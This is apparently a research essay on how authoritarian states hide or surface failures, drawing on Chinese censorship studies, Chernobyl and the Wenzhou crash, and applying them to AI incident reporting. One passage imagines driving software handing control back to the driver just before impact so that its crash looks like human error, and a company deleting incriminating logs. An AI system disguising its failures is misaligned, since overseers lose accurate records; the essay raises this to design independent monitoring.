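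Night lights are a weaker measure of economic growth than they appear. Martinez used an older series of satellite images, which Gibson (2021), in *Better Night Lights Data, For Longer*, criticises for blurring, poor calibration and an upper limit on the brightness it can record. Gibson and Boe-Gibson (2020), in *Three Facts About Night Lights Data*, found that lights predict differences in GDP between places far better than they predict GDP growth. These flaws would create a false difference between autocracies and democracies only if they affected the two differently, which is possible. Chiovelli, Michalopoulos and colleagues (2025) have since built a corrected series for 1992 to 2023 that tracks local development better, especially over time. Repeating Martinez's test with this series would help show whether the flaws affected the result.

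An average for all autocracies is also weak evidence about any one of them. Clark, Pinkovskiy and Sala-i-Martin (2017), in *China's GDP Growth May be Understated*, used night lights to decide how much weight to give bank loans, electricity production and other indicators of Chinese growth. Their estimate for late 2015 was slightly above the official rate. This result conflicts with Martinez less than it seems to, because they scaled their estimates to fit official growth up to 2012. If China had overstated growth by a steady proportion throughout, their later estimates would include the same overstatement.

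Clark and colleagues also report that provincial GDP figures from 2004 to 2013 added up to about 5.6% more than the national figure on average, a discrepancy that any central statistician could see. Exaggeration by provincial leaders is a common explanation, though not the only one. Li Keqiang, a provincial leader who later became premier, told an American diplomat that official statistics were "man-made" and that he watched electricity, rail freight and bank loans instead. Some senior officials evidently knew not to trust the figures, but they couldn't tell from a total which county had falsified its numbers. Nian (2023), in *Curbing Bureaucratic Information Manipulation*, considers such manipulation especially severe in China because leaders' careers depend heavily on growth and their superiors lack other sources of information, such as media exposure and protests.

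### Which AI failures could an instrument record?

Applying this to AI requires inference. An air monitor works because nobody has to decide that the air is dirty, and because the official who would be blamed doesn't handle the reading. It also records the hours when the air is clean, so it shows how often the air is dirty, which voluntary reports cannot. Some AI failures come close to meeting these conditions.

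| Failure | What an instrument can record | What a person must still judge |
|---|---|---|
| Service outage | Whether the system answered, and how quickly | How much harm the interruption did |
| Vehicle crash | Speed, braking, impact, and whether automated driving was on | Whether the software was at fault |
| Security event | Logins, changed permissions, deleted or copied files | Whether the action was authorised |
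| Bad medical advice | What the system recommended and what happened to the patient | Whether the advice was wrong and caused the harm |
| Unfair decisions | Each decision and the data behind it | What counts as unfair |
| Fraud using AI | Perhaps the conversation with the system | Whether the user was lying about the purpose |

Outages are the easiest failures to detect from outside, because anyone with access to a service can send it a test question every minute and note whether it responds. The operator therefore has little chance of hiding one. Reports of outages are also among those a good incident system needs least, since users notice outages anyway.

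Crashes and security events are more promising, but the company usually controls the instrument that records them. Software that hands control back to the driver just before an impact could make its own crash look like human error. A rule could deal with that by counting any crash within a set time after the handover. A company could also delete an embarrassing log, unless a separate body received a copy as the events happened. That body's income should not depend on the company, for the reason the monitoring firms illustrate. In a state that already watches its citizens closely, a live feed of users' activity would risk adding to the surveillance.

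Automatic recording would be especially useful for near misses. An engineer who cancels an AI agent's mass deletion just in time may prefer to say nothing, but the log would still contain the command and the cancellation.

For failures that depend on judgment, measuring outcomes may be a partial substitute. Suppose a government introduced an AI system for sorting emergency patients at different hospitals on different dates, which the hospitals did not choose. It could then compare each hospital's death rates before and after the start date, and with those of hospitals still waiting for the system, much as Greenstone and colleagues did with cities. This could reveal harm that no doctor had reported, but not which patients the system had failed or why. Tying hospital directors' promotions to those death rates would create another death ceiling.

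## Field experiments and studies of censorship and complaints

Many failures become known only because someone complains. In China, people can post online or go to an official, and researchers have studied both. They have recorded which posts censors delete, submitted their own, read leaked orders and e-mails, and arranged complaints about real polluters. This work covers the websites, newspapers and local offices that news of an AI failure would probably pass through, though none of it concerns AI.

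### Which posts censors delete

Chinese websites do much of the censoring themselves, because the government can fine them or shut them down. Their human censors read posts and usually delete unwanted ones within a day. For *How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression*, King, Pan and Roberts (2013) used software to download posts from 1,382 sites before the censors reached them, then checked which had been deleted. They analysed 127,283 posts on 85 topics from the first half of 2011. On average, censors deleted about 13%.

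King and colleagues tested whether censors target criticism of the state or whether they target collective action, meaning people acting together without the government's direction. They found 87 sudden bursts of discussion and traced each to an event. In bursts about collective action, such as a protest, the share of deleted posts was on average 27 percentage points higher than at other times. In bursts about government policy or other news, it was slightly lower than usual.

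Censors deleted about 80% of posts about three collective action events, including protests in Inner Mongolia, and about 10% of posts on three policy topics, including the one-child policy. Within each group, the rate was about the same for posts that supported the government and posts that attacked it. Censors left up a post that named a city and accused its officials of greed and contempt for life, but deleted one that praised the government's housing policy and condemned a man who set off bombs over it.

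The example closest to an incident report concerns lead poisoning in Jiangsu province. People wrote that battery factories had made children ill and that hospitals would not release the test results. Villagers had gathered at a factory to demand answers, and censors deleted much of the discussion. One parent's complaint about a hospital might well have survived, but deletion became likely once victims discovered a shared problem and acted on it together, which is also when outsiders could have started to see a pattern.

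### Planting posts to test the censors

These data missed anything that websites had blocked before publication. King, Pan and Roberts therefore ran an experiment for *Reverse-engineering Censorship in China* (2014). Their team submitted 1,200 original posts to 100 Chinese sites between April and July 2013. They randomly assigned each account to support the government on a collective action event and criticise it on another topic, or the reverse.

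Writing about a collective action event raised the chance of censorship by roughly 20 to 40 percentage points. Criticising the government or writing about corruption made no clear difference.

In the same experiment, automatic filters on two-thirds of the websites held back at least some posts for review. The filters held 40% of all the team's posts, and 63% of those never appeared, so about a quarter of the total went unpublished. The filters seem to have matched keywords, and did little to pick out posts about collective action. Words typical of the held posts included "government", "law" and "incident". Someone who described an AI failure in careful official language could therefore set off a filter without mentioning a protest.

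Later work has challenged the idea that criticism as such doesn't matter. Three of the four collective action events in the experiment involved Tibetans, Uyghurs or the dissident artist Ai Weiwei, so posts about them also touched on the Communist Party's right to rule. Shao, whose findings Talgatova's review describes, tried to separate the two in *The Dilemma of Criticism* (2018). Shao asked 59 Chinese media professionals in 2015 to rate the sensitivity of 22 invented stories from 1 to 7. Each person saw only one version of a story. One story, for example, had a corrupt official who worked for either a province or the central government.

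A stronger challenge to the Party raised the rating by 1.26 points, and potential for collective action raised it by 1.50. A worse failure of public services, such as an accident that injured more people, had no significant effect on its own, but it raised the rating when the story also challenged the Party.

Shao's survey therefore supports the finding about collective action but not the claim that criticism is irrelevant. The survey is small, and it records what journalists expect censors to do. The fourth event in the experiment, a village protest against local officials over land for a golf course, also suggests that protest matters by itself, because censors still deleted more posts about it. Part of the disagreement may come from the medium. King and colleagues studied ordinary people's posts, while Shao asked about professional news, and users may be able to write things that newspapers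 can't print.

### What central and provincial censors hide

Leaked orders show the rules for newspapers and news sites more directly. *China's Media Censorship* (Tai 2014) analysed 1,403 of these orders, issued between 2007 and 2013 by more than 30 central and local bodies. Some banned a story, and others required editors to follow the official version, play the story down or promote it.

Provincial bodies banned stories outright in 64% of their orders, compared with 56% for central bodies. They also focused more on officials (17% against 13%) and on disasters and accidents (14% against 10%). Central bodies focused more on foreign affairs and separatism. Tai concludes that the centre mainly protects the regime's stability, while provinces hide local bad news that could damage careers. A Shanghai official told Tai that banning a story was also safer than telling journalists how to cover it,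 because Beijing would blame the local office if its guidance was wrong.

These differences are modest, and the one for accidents is only marginally significant. The sample depends on what frustrated journalists chose to leak, and 43% of the local orders came from a single province, Guangdong. The type of medium mattered more than the level of government. The Central Propaganda Department, which oversees traditional media, banned stories in 51% of its orders. The central office that regulated online news at the time did so in 73%, a higher share than in the provincial orders.

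Central bodies can also restrict news of an accident in ways that keep people from learning what went wrong. After two trains collided near Wenzhou in July 2011, the Central Propaganda Department told the media to report official casualty figures, to cover blood donors and helpful taxi drivers, and not to investigate the causes. On the same day, the internet regulator ordered websites to remove all but one recent article and said it would check in 30 minutes.

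### How complaints get lost on the way up

China's government also invites complaints directly, through petition offices, telephone hotlines, websites and apps. Pan and Chen (2018), in *Concealing Corruption*, set out the case for this, citing the political scientist Martin Dimitrov among others. Citizens have little reason to collude with a corrupt official, so in theory their complaints should be more reliable than reports from the secret monitors in the model by Egorov and colleagues. King and colleagues mention another of Dimitrov's arguments, that regimes collapse when people stop bringing them grievances, because people stop when they no longer regard the state as legitimate. A fall in complaints, like a fall in incident reports, could then be a bad sign.

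In *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, Chen, Pan and Xu (2016) tested 2,103 counties and found that only about a third of county governments responded to citizens' online demands.

Xinhua, the state news agency, and many Party and government offices also send leaders internal reports. Outsiders can rarely check what these reports leave out. But in December 2014, an archive of e-mails leaked from the propaganda department of one prefecture, a level of government between the county and the province. Pan and Chen found 643 internal reports in it, describing 3,423 online complaints from 2012 to 2014. The department had sent some reports to the province and kept others within the prefecture, so Pan and Chen could compare what it knew with what it passed on.

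The department was less likely to pass complaints on to the province if they accused the prefecture government of embezzlement, graft or violence than if they concerned matters such as pollution or schools. It was also less likely to pass on accusations against a county if the county's leaders had worked with the prefecture's leaders or came from the same place. The quality of the complaints does not easily explain this pattern, because people have no obvious reason to make weaker accusations against well-connected counties.

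The department mostly withheld information and did not falsify what it sent. The province therefore received accurate accounts of real complaints but had little way of telling that others were missing. Most of the complaints also stayed online, on websites the prefecture could not censor. A failure can thus be public without appearing in the reports that superiors rely on.

The incentive came from the way China promotes officials. A prefecture's leaders decide the career of the propaganda chief who reports on them. In a few agencies, such as those for civil aviation, railways and customs, officials instead answer mainly to superiors in the same agency. That may be one reason upward reporting seems to work fairly well in Chinese aviation, although Pan and Chen did not study it. This structure doesn't make an agency open with the public, as the orders about the Wenzhou crash show.

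The leaked e-mails are detailed evidence about a single prefecture, and nobody knows how typical it was. Internal reports by Xinhua journalists may be harder for local leaders to filter, since the agency belongs to the central government, but the e-mails can't show whether they are.

### An experiment with public and private complaints

Even when officials know about a failure, they may not correct it. Buntaine, Greenstone and colleagues (2024), in *Does the Squeaky Wheel Get More Grease?*, studied 24,620 industrial plants with automatic emissions monitors. The readings go to regulators and the public every hour, so local regulators could see when a plant exceeded its limits. More than a third of the plants still exceeded them at some point in 2019.

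From May to December 2020, volunteers recruited through environmental organisations complained when plants broke the limits. The researchers randomly assigned each plant to one of three groups.

| Group | Share of plants | What volunteers did after a violation | Violations per 10,000 plant-days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No complaint | 1/7 | Nothing | 94 |
| Private complaint | 5/7 | Contacted the regulator, the plant or both, out of public view | 71 |
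| Public complaint | 1/7 | Posted on Weibo, a site similar to Twitter, and tagged the local regulator | 36 |

Private complaints cut violations by about 24% and public ones by about 62%, although the wording was nearly the same. Public complaints also reduced the average sulphur dioxide concentration in the plants' emissions by 12%. Private complaints worked about as well whether they went to the plant or the regulator.

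Buntaine and colleagues tested whether visibility was the reason by paying a marketing company to add about ten likes and shares to half of the Weibo posts. Regulators became 40% more likely to reply and nearly 65% more likely to inspect. The researchers also checked whether regulators had neglected other plants. They compared cities where 95% of plants were in the complaint groups with cities where 70% were, and found no sign that the remaining plants polluted more.

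Local regulators told the researchers that politicians want them to be lenient with important employers, but that a protest over pollution can end a career. They said a public complaint makes protest seem more likely, which gives them a reason to act.

This study provides the strongest evidence in the section because it randomised the complaints and measured emissions from chimneys and pipes. The conditions were unusually favourable. The law set a numerical limit, official data showed the breach, and most large plants already owned the equipment needed to comply but had switched it off to save energy. The researchers also filtered out false alarms, finding that only 5,366 of 12,596 apparent violations were real.

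### Where the evidence conflicts and how well it has aged

The studies broadly agree that higher levels of government want to hear about local failures and that local governments try to suppress the news. Beijing publishes emissions data that embarrass local regulators, while provinces ban more stories and one prefecture does not pass accusations up to its superiors. This pattern does not extend to failures by national bodies, which the central government has its own reasons to hide.

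King and colleagues found that censors did not single out posts about corruption, but Pan and Chen found that the prefecture deleted accusations of wrongdoing from websites it managed. These findings can both be true because a prefecture controls only a few of the sites that people use.

Publicity creates a harder conflict. Public complaints worked in the pollution experiment because they hinted at collective action, which is also what leads censors to delete posts. The experiment tested only ten likes and shares, so it doesn't show what would happen with ten thousand. *The Dilemma of Criticism* describes a case at the other extreme, in which censors suppressed *Under the Dome*, a documentary about China's environment, after it had been viewed hundreds of millions of times. A complaint probably works best when enough people see it to worry a local regulator but too few to alarm a censor.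 None of these studies shows how large an audience censors will tolerate.

Most of the evidence is also old. The posts, orders, e-mails and survey all date from 2015 or earlier, and Xi Jinping's government has tightened control of the media since then. The finding that censors tolerate harsh criticism is the most likely to be out of date. For example, King and colleagues found that after Xi visited a Beijing bun shop in December 2013, censors deleted 18% of critical posts about the visit and 14% of supportive ones, which is not a clear difference.

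The pollution experiment is better evidence for the later period. In 2020, after years of tighter control, a public complaint about a named company could still lead inspectors to visit it. But pollution was an official priority and the government explicitly encouraged such complaints, so the result may not apply to subjects without that support.

Local officials probably still filter complaints, because the filtering depends more on who controls promotions than on how strict the censors are. Tighter censorship could make it worse. Most of the complaints that the prefecture withheld were still online, where a determined provincial official could have found them. If national websites delete more, fewer such complaints will stay online.

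### Reporting an AI failure

We can only infer how these findings apply to AI, and the prospects for reporting differ for users, engineers and outside testers. Suppose a hospital's AI system wrongly sends a patient home. The patient could probably post about it, unless a keyword filter blocked the post. If the pollution results carry over, publicly tagging the local health authority would do more than messaging it privately. If other patients replied with the same story and agreed to meet at the hospital, censors might delete the whole discussion, including posts that only described the fault.

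The censorship that King and colleagues describe leaves many individual complaints in place but can remove them when people start to connect them. Losing those connections would seriously harm AI incident reporting, because a single report rarely shows whether the model is at fault or the hospital used it badly. Similar reports from several hospitals would be stronger evidence of a fault in the model.

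The outcome would also depend on who was to blame. Local officials have little reason to protect a software company from another province. If the county's leaders had chosen the system, the complaint would look more like the accusations that never left the prefecture.

The pollution volunteers did not reveal who they were, and the researchers learned of no reprisals against them. But a company could often work out which of its engineers had reported a fault, and none of these studies measured what happens to people who report on their employers. A private report may be an engineer's only realistic choice, and private complaints did have some effect on polluters. However, regulators could check those complaints against official readings, while an AI company may hold the only logs. An engineer's report would therefore need to include enough evidence for someone else to reproduce the fault.

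Outside testing of AI systems comes closest to the conditions of the pollution experiment. Anyone with access to a medical chatbot can ask it the same 100 questions and count the dangerous answers, and a regulator could repeat the test, much as an inspector can measure a plant's emissions. But the plants were subject to a legal limit. Without a similar standard for the chatbot, the company could dispute whether five dangerous answers in 100 counted as a failure. And if a national regulator had approved the chatbot, the tester could no longer count on the central government wanting to hear about the problem, because the mistake would be partly its own.

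## Soviet nuclear accidents and faults that were known but not shared

When Unit 4 of the Chernobyl nuclear power station in Soviet Ukraine exploded on 26 April 1986, Soviet engineers had known for years about the two design flaws that made the explosion possible. They had measured both flaws and written to one another about them, but no one had told the control room operators how dangerous the flaws were. The ministry that could have ordered a repair was also responsible for the design, so it had reason to play down the problem.

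The fullest account is the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA)'s *The Chernobyl Accident* (1992), which specialists call INSAG-7. It includes a 1991 report by a Soviet commission under Nikolai Shteynberg. Archives have since released records from the Politburo, the Communist Party's ruling committee, and the KGB, the secret police.

### Two flaws in the reactor

Chernobyl's reactor was an RBMK, a Soviet design in which water flows past uranium fuel in tubes that run through a large stack of graphite. The graphite slows neutrons, which keeps the chain reaction going. The water carries away heat and absorbs some neutrons. Steam absorbs fewer, so when the water boils the reaction speeds up, which makes more heat and more steam. Engineers call this effect a positive void coefficient, where a void is a steam bubble.

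The designers calculated that if a reactor lost all its water, the reaction would speed up at first and then die out. Later calculations, the earliest from 1980, showed that it would keep growing and that reactivity (the tendency of the reaction to grow) would rise by 5β, where β is the share of neutrons that appear only after a delay. Below 1β, the reaction needs these delayed neutrons to grow, which gives the control rods time to act, but above 1β power can multiply in a fraction of a second.

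The second flaw was in the control rods, which absorb neutrons and so slow the reaction. Most RBMK rods had a length of graphite hanging below the absorbing part, to keep water out of the space that part left when it was raised. When an operator raised a rod fully, the graphite sat in the middle of the 7-metre-high core, with 1.25 metres of water above and below it. As the rod came down, the graphite pushed out the lower water. Graphite absorbs fewer neutrons than water, so the reaction briefly sped up at the bottom of the core. At 0.4 metres per second, the graphite took about three seconds to travel the 1.25 metres.

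This hardly mattered if only a few rods were fully raised. Operators tracked the "operating reactivity margin", roughly the amount of absorption still in the core, measured in rods, and were supposed to keep it at 15 or more. Research after the accident showed that with a margin of 7, an emergency shutdown would have added reactivity for the first eight seconds.

On the night of the accident, the staff were testing whether a turbine could briefly power the cooling pumps as it slowed down. The reactor's power had fallen almost to zero, and they had raised rods to bring it back up. The margin was about 8, but the control room had no live display of it. At 01:23:40 an engineer pressed the emergency shutdown button, and three seconds later alarms registered a surge in power. The IAEA considers the rods "probably a decisive contributory factor", but accepts that nobody may ever know for certain.

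### What the designers knew and the operators did not

On 30 November 1975, a fuel channel ruptured at Unit 1 of the Leningrad plant, the first RBMK power station, and radioactive material escaped. The official cause was a manufacturing defect. But according to Shteynberg's report, members of a commission set up by the Ministry of Medium Machine Building understood that the design was to blame. The ministry was responsible for the reactor's design and also built nuclear weapons. In 1976 the Kurchatov Institute, the reactor's scientific supervisor, called for an additional, faster shutdown system, but none was installed until after the Chernobyl accident.

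The operators did get a new rule that required the chief engineer's permission to continue if the margin fell below 26 rods, and a shutdown if it fell below 15. Anatoly Dyatlov, the deputy chief engineer who ran the 1986 test, wrote in Nuclear Engineering International that staff thought the rule was there to help them spread power evenly through the core. Dyatlov went to prison over the accident and had good reason to present the staff as uninformed. But Shteynberg's commission found that the operating procedures described the margin in the same way and did not mention that the emergency shutdown depended on it.

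People are more likely to break a rule if they don't know what it protects them from. Chernobyl's operating rules required staff to shut down the reactor if its reactivity margin fell below the equivalent of 15 control rods, but nobody had told them that with a low margin, an emergency shutdown could increase the reactor's power. On the morning before the accident the margin fell to 13.2, and the staff kept the reactor running. An AI developer could create a similar risk by telling hospitals not to use a system on certain patients without describing the failures that led to the restriction.

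In late 1983, engineers measured the rod effect while starting up two new reactors, at Ignalina in Lithuania and at Chernobyl's Unit 4. That December, the Kurchatov Institute warned that an emergency shutdown at reduced power might add reactivity, and that closer analysis would probably reveal other dangerous situations. It proposed redesigning the rods and, until then, limiting how many could be fully raised.

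The design institute wrote to several plants on 2 February 1984 in a much calmer tone. In the letter, which the website Forgotten Chernobyl has published in translation, the designers called the effect "a known phenomenon" and said they had measured it at no more than 0.03β. They said they had never seen it when all the rods dropped together, because some were always partly inserted. This was reassuring only as long as operators did not raise nearly all the rods. The designers proposed that operators fully raise no more than 150 of the reactor's 211 rods.

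This letter's mailing list included Chernobyl's director, Viktor Bryukhanov, which complicates the claim that nobody told the plants, though it isn't clear whether he read it. According to the Soviet Politburo's top-secret record, *CC CPSU Politburo Session July 3 1986* (1986), Bryukhanov told the country's leaders that he had not known the reason for the 15-rod limit, or that "something similar" had happened at Leningrad in 1975. Nobody put the 150-rod limit into the operating procedures or explained the danger to control room staff. Even that limit might not have been enough, since Shteynberg's commission found that it would have allowed a margin of only 3 to 5 rods.

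### Where the information stopped

Engineers noticed the rod effect, recorded it and told the institutes in charge of the design, but the later steps of reporting failed. At the July session a Politburo member asked whether anyone had analysed and summarised accidents at nuclear stations. Boris Shcherbina, who led the government's investigation, replied that ministries had discussed every event but that there was no summary resolution. In the previous five years, Soviet nuclear stations had made 1,042 emergency shutdowns, 381 of them at stations with RBMK reactors.

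The faults went uncorrected partly because of cost. The designers had made the shutdown system reduce power gradually in most emergencies, because the electricity grid depended heavily on these stations. Until 1984 the nuclear safety regulator was a division of the ministry responsible for the design, so an engineer with doubts had no independent authority to turn to. Russian Life (2016) cites the historian David Marples, who wrote that at least one official lost his job for trying to draw attention to the reactor's defects.

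The Soviet leadership also had a secret monitor, the KGB, like the ruler in the model by Egorov, Guriev and Sonin. In *Information about Several Problems in the Use of Atomic Energy Stations*, the KGB officer Samoilov (1983) named Leningrad, Kursk and Chernobyl as the country's most dangerous nuclear plants. Another officer, Turko (1984), passed on specialists' doubts about Chernobyl's reactors in *Report from Colonel M.A. Turko*. Rappler reports, citing Ukraine's security service, that the Moscow leadership received a warning about Chernobyl in 1983.

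So the secret police did not help the nuclear industry hide all bad news from the leadership. But Samoilov's main worry was that these reactors had no protective shell and that adding one was impractical. The memo does not mention the control rods. Even an honest secret monitor may miss the most urgent fault if it lacks the expertise to find it.

The KGB also helped keep the public uninformed. In 1982, a fuel channel ruptured at Chernobyl's Unit 1 and released radiation. The authorities concealed the accident, and a KGB report described measures "to prevent panic and provocative rumors". The energy ministry removed the chief engineer but, as Shcherbina told the Politburo, never established the cause.

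### The delayed announcement and the first explanation

The Politburo held an emergency session two days after the Chernobyl explosion. According to the record, members heard that the work at the plant had followed procedure, that specialists suspected a hydrogen explosion and that a radioactive cloud had spread 60 kilometres. The cloud had already reached Sweden, some 1,450 kilometres away. *Top Secret Chernobyl* (Savranskaya, 2020) describes a CIA memo indicating that the agency learned of the accident on the day of the session, first from Sweden and then from the official Soviet announcement.

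In July, Gorbachev asked why news of the cloud had first come from the Swedes. The head of the state weather service replied that his agency had informed the Ukrainian government at 11:20 on the morning of the accident. The Party leader of neighbouring Belarus said his republic had received nothing. The news had gone up one chain of command but had not reached another republic in danger.

The Swedish measurements made the accident impossible to hide, but they did not show its cause. Shcherbina told the Politburo about both design flaws. He said the void effect was twice as strong as the designers had projected and called RBMK reactors "potentially dangerous", but he still ranked the operators' mistakes as the main cause. A deputy minister, Alexander Meshkov, insisted that the reactor was safe if people followed the rules. Gorbachev, who came to see openness as a way to discipline officials,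 accused Meshkov of trying to conceal obvious facts.

The public account that month was simpler. Papers Past's *‘Gross breaches’ caused accident* records that the leadership dismissed four officials, including the head of the safety regulator, a deputy director of the design institute, and Meshkov. In August, Soviet experts told an IAEA meeting in Vienna that the staff had committed an extremely improbable combination of violations. They acknowledged the void effect but left out the fault in the rods. The IAEA's advisers found this explanation plausible and largely repeated it.

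Foreign scientists then tried to reproduce the explosion from the data released in Vienna. Some could not match the power surge using the void effect alone, so they suggested that the control rods had contributed. Soviet experts acknowledged the rod effect at a conference in 1987. The partial Soviet disclosure had given outsiders enough data to work out what was missing.

Shteynberg's commission reported in 1991, and the IAEA revised its account the next year. Several of the supposed violations had not been violations.

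| What the IAEA reported in 1986 | What it concluded in 1992 |
|---|---|
| Rules forbade steady operation below 700 megawatts | No such rule existed, though it should have |
| Staff broke the rules by disabling emergency cooling | The chief engineer could authorise this and had done so, and it did not affect the accident |
| Staff blocked a shutdown signal that would have saved the reactor | Procedures required this at low power, and the signal might have destroyed the reactor sooner |
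| Staff left too little absorption in the core | This was a violation, but staff did not know why it was so dangerous |

The IAEA still criticised the operators for changing the test on the spot when the reactor was in a very different state from the one they had planned for. Its main change was to put more weight on the reactor's design, the lack of communication and the weak regulator.

### Repairs before disclosure

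Soviet engineers began planning repairs long before their government publicly admitted the rod fault. Within a month and a half of the Chernobyl accident, they had a plan to add fixed absorbers to the remaining RBMK reactors, double the minimum margin to 30 rods and keep rods at least 1.2 metres inside the core. They later replaced the rods with a design that left no water beneath the graphite. They also cut full insertion time from 18 seconds to 12 and added a separate system of 24 fast rods that acts within 2.5 seconds.

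The IAEA relied on Soviet statements for most of this, and Shteynberg's commission described some of the work as unfinished in 1991. But the repairs addressed flaws the designers had known about, even while the government was publicly blaming the staff. The flaws could therefore be corrected without publicity about the rods, at least once a disaster had made the danger of inaction obvious. Shcherbina warned the Politburo that the changes would make the stations less economical, and it's hard to see the leadership accepting that in 1984 because of a calm letter about 0.03β.

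In the spring of 1986, before the accident, the journalist Lyubov Kovalevska criticised the plant's construction in a Ukrainian writers' weekly, according to Russian Life. This fits Lorentzen's account of partial censorship, since poor building work was a local failing, whereas the fault in the rods was part of a national design.

It took years for franker accounts of Chernobyl to be published. In November 1988, the physicist and dissident Andrei Sakharov complained to Gorbachev that someone was obstructing a book about the disaster, and argued that foreigners should not know more about it than Soviet citizens. The book, *Chernobyl Notebook* (Medvedev, 1989), appeared in abridged form in a Moscow magazine the following June. The regulator set up Shteynberg's commission eight months later. Greater openness may have made the commission's report possible, but the timing alone does not prove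 that.

### Kyshtym

The Soviet government kept an earlier nuclear accident secret for more than three decades. On 29 September 1957, a tank of radioactive waste exploded at a plutonium plant near Kyshtym, in the Urals, after its cooling failed. The authorities moved about 10,000 people out of the contaminated area over the next two years but did not publicly confirm the accident until 1989.

Western governments could have revealed the accident sooner. When the exiled Soviet biologist Zhores Medvedev (no relation to the *Notebook*'s author) described it in *New Scientist* in 1976, the chairman of Britain's atomic energy authority dismissed the story as rubbish. The following year, the CIA responded to a freedom of information request by releasing documents which showed that it had held reports of the accident for years. Critics suspected that the agency had kept quiet to protect the American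 nuclear industry, though it may also have wanted to protect its sources. In either case, the public learned what a foreign government knew only after someone outside government pressed for its release.

Soviet specialists used what they had learned from the Kyshtym accident, but the public and nuclear operators in other countries could not learn from it. Savranskaya records that in January 1992 Evgeny Velikhov, a physicist who had advised Gorbachev on Chernobyl, told a visiting American delegation that experience at Kyshtym suggested the area around Chernobyl would be more or less safe after thirty years.

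### The trouble with starting from disasters

Historians study Chernobyl's warnings because the reactor exploded. Suppose engineers in a secretive industry fix 95 of every 100 faults they discover, and those in an open industry fix 98. If each industry has one disaster, investigators will find an ignored warning behind both, but neither investigation will reveal the difference in repair rates. Comparing the repair rates would require a list of all known faults, including the ones engineers fixed.

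Nobody has such a list for the Soviet Union, but some secret reports did lead to repairs. Samoilov mentions a 1982 cable fire at an Armenian plant that cut power to the reactor's main components and prompted the development of an emergency system for flooding the core. The designers said in 1984 that plants had already cut the graphite off one type of control rod, used for automatic regulation, on all operating RBMK reactors. The Soviet system could correct faults without publicity, though these examples don't show how often it did.

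Party censorship is also hard to separate from military secrecy in these cases. The ministry behind the RBMK built nuclear weapons, and the designers' 1984 letter referred to institutes by post-box codes instead of names. The Kyshtym accident happened at a weapons plant. A Chinese company that sells a chatbot to the public works under much less secrecy, so these cases may be a better guide to military AI than to consumer products.

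Warnings also failed to reach nuclear operators in the United States. In September 1977 a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. A misleading water-level reading led the operators to cut back emergency cooling, but the reactor was running at only 9% power and they found the problem in about 20 minutes. Engineers at the manufacturer, Babcock & Wilcox, warned in internal memos that the same mistake at full power could damage the core. The company had still not passed their advice on to other plants on 28 March 1979, when a valve of the same kind stuck open at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania. Operators made the same mistake, and about half the core melted.

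The American and Soviet failures look much alike before the accidents. In both countries the designers knew something important that the operators didn't, even though no censor stopped Babcock & Wilcox from alerting its customers. The countries differed more after the accidents. A presidential commission published the history of the Davis-Besse warnings within seven months of the accident at Three Mile Island. Soviet experts took about 17 months to acknowledge the rod effect, and the commission that set out the history of the warnings reported five years after the Chernobyl explosion. The American findings were available to Soviet engineers well before 1986, but the IAEA concluded that the Soviet Union had not acted on them.

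## Chinese accidents since 2002 and what was hidden or corrected

China since 2002 is a closer comparison for commercial AI than the Soviet nuclear industry is, because its hospitals, railways and airlines serve the public and its government has at times published detailed accounts of what went wrong. The important questions in each case below are who knew first, what information reached Beijing, what the public learned and what changed.

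### SARS and the reporting system that followed

SARS, a new and sometimes fatal form of pneumonia, appeared in the southern province of Guangdong in November 2002, and local doctors were the first to notice it. Under secrecy rules, an outbreak was a state secret until the health ministry announced it. In late January 2003, experts described the disease in a top-secret report to the provincial health bureau. According to the political scientist Yanzhong Huang, nobody with clearance to open it was available for three days. The bureau then sent hospitals a bulletin, but many staff were away for the New Year holiday.

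Guangdong released its first SARS figures on 11 February 2003, reporting 305 cases and five deaths. Ten days later an infected doctor from the province checked into a Hong Kong hotel and infected other guests, who carried the virus to Vietnam, Singapore and Canada.

The concealment continued in Beijing. On 3 April the health minister said the city had 12 cases. Jiang Yanyong, a retired military surgeon, wrote to two broadcasters that one military hospital alone had 60 patients, and *Time* magazine published his claim. Military hospitals did not report to the city's health authorities, so some officials may not have known about these patients. On 20 April the government raised Beijing's total from 37 to 339 and dismissed the minister and the mayor.

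The government then rebuilt disease reporting. Local offices had been adding up paper reports and passing on monthly totals. From January 2004, hospitals entered each case on a website, where officials at every level could see it immediately. In a second scheme, the government asked doctors to report any pneumonia they couldn't explain, so that a disease could be reported before it had a name. This reporting resembles the automatic pollution monitors, except that a doctor still has to decide to file the report.

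The new system had some success. In 2013 most early cases of H7N9, a type of bird flu, were reported through the scheme for unexplained pneumonia, and China announced the outbreak about six weeks after the first known patient fell ill. But a later review of the records found that doctors had underused the scheme for years.

The national reporting system largely failed at the start of COVID-19. On 27 December 2019 Zhang Jixian, a doctor in Wuhan, reported several patients with an unexplained pneumonia, and the news reached district and city health officials. *The New York Times* reported in March 2020 that hospitals had kept cases out of the national system because local officials wanted to decide what went into it. National health officials learned of the outbreak after someone leaked two of the city's internal notices online on 30 December.

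The city announced 27 cases the next day. Police reprimanded Li Wenliang, an eye doctor who had warned colleagues in a private chat. Wuhan reported no new cases for much of early January, and the government did not confirm until 20 January that the virus was spreading between people. Wuhan's mayor later told state television that a local government could release such information only with authorisation.

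Beijing learned of the 2019 outbreak within days, compared with weeks or months in 2003, but probably more because of the leak than the website. Local concealment also can't explain the whole delay. National officials knew of the outbreak by 3 January, and as part of their response they told laboratories not to publish findings about the virus without permission. The 2004 reforms had sped up reporting to the capital but left the control over publication in place.

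### The Wenzhou train collision

On 23 July 2011 a high-speed train ran into the back of another on a viaduct near Wenzhou, in eastern China, killing 40 people. Lightning had blown a fuse in the equipment that sent the signalling system data on which sections of track were occupied. The system kept using the last data it had received, from when the track was empty, so the signal stayed green. Safe signalling equipment shows red when it loses its data.

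It isn't clear that anyone knew about this flaw beforehand. The official inquiry found that the designers had not tested the equipment properly and that the railways ministry had approved it without an adequate review. The ministry could have found the flaw, but it was in a hurry to open new lines.

In the leaked orders, the propaganda authorities told journalists not to investigate the causes. The orders worked only briefly. Passengers had posted from the wreck, millions of people discussed the collision on Weibo, and workers had buried part of a carriage at the site, which looked like destruction of evidence. Five days after the collision, a senior railway official publicly blamed a design flaw in the signals. Premier Wen Jiabao visited the site the same day and promised an open investigation.

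The government published its inquiry report on 28 December, after missing its September deadline. The report criticised the ministry, named 54 officials for punishment, and described the design fault in a way that an engineer at another signalling company could have learned from.

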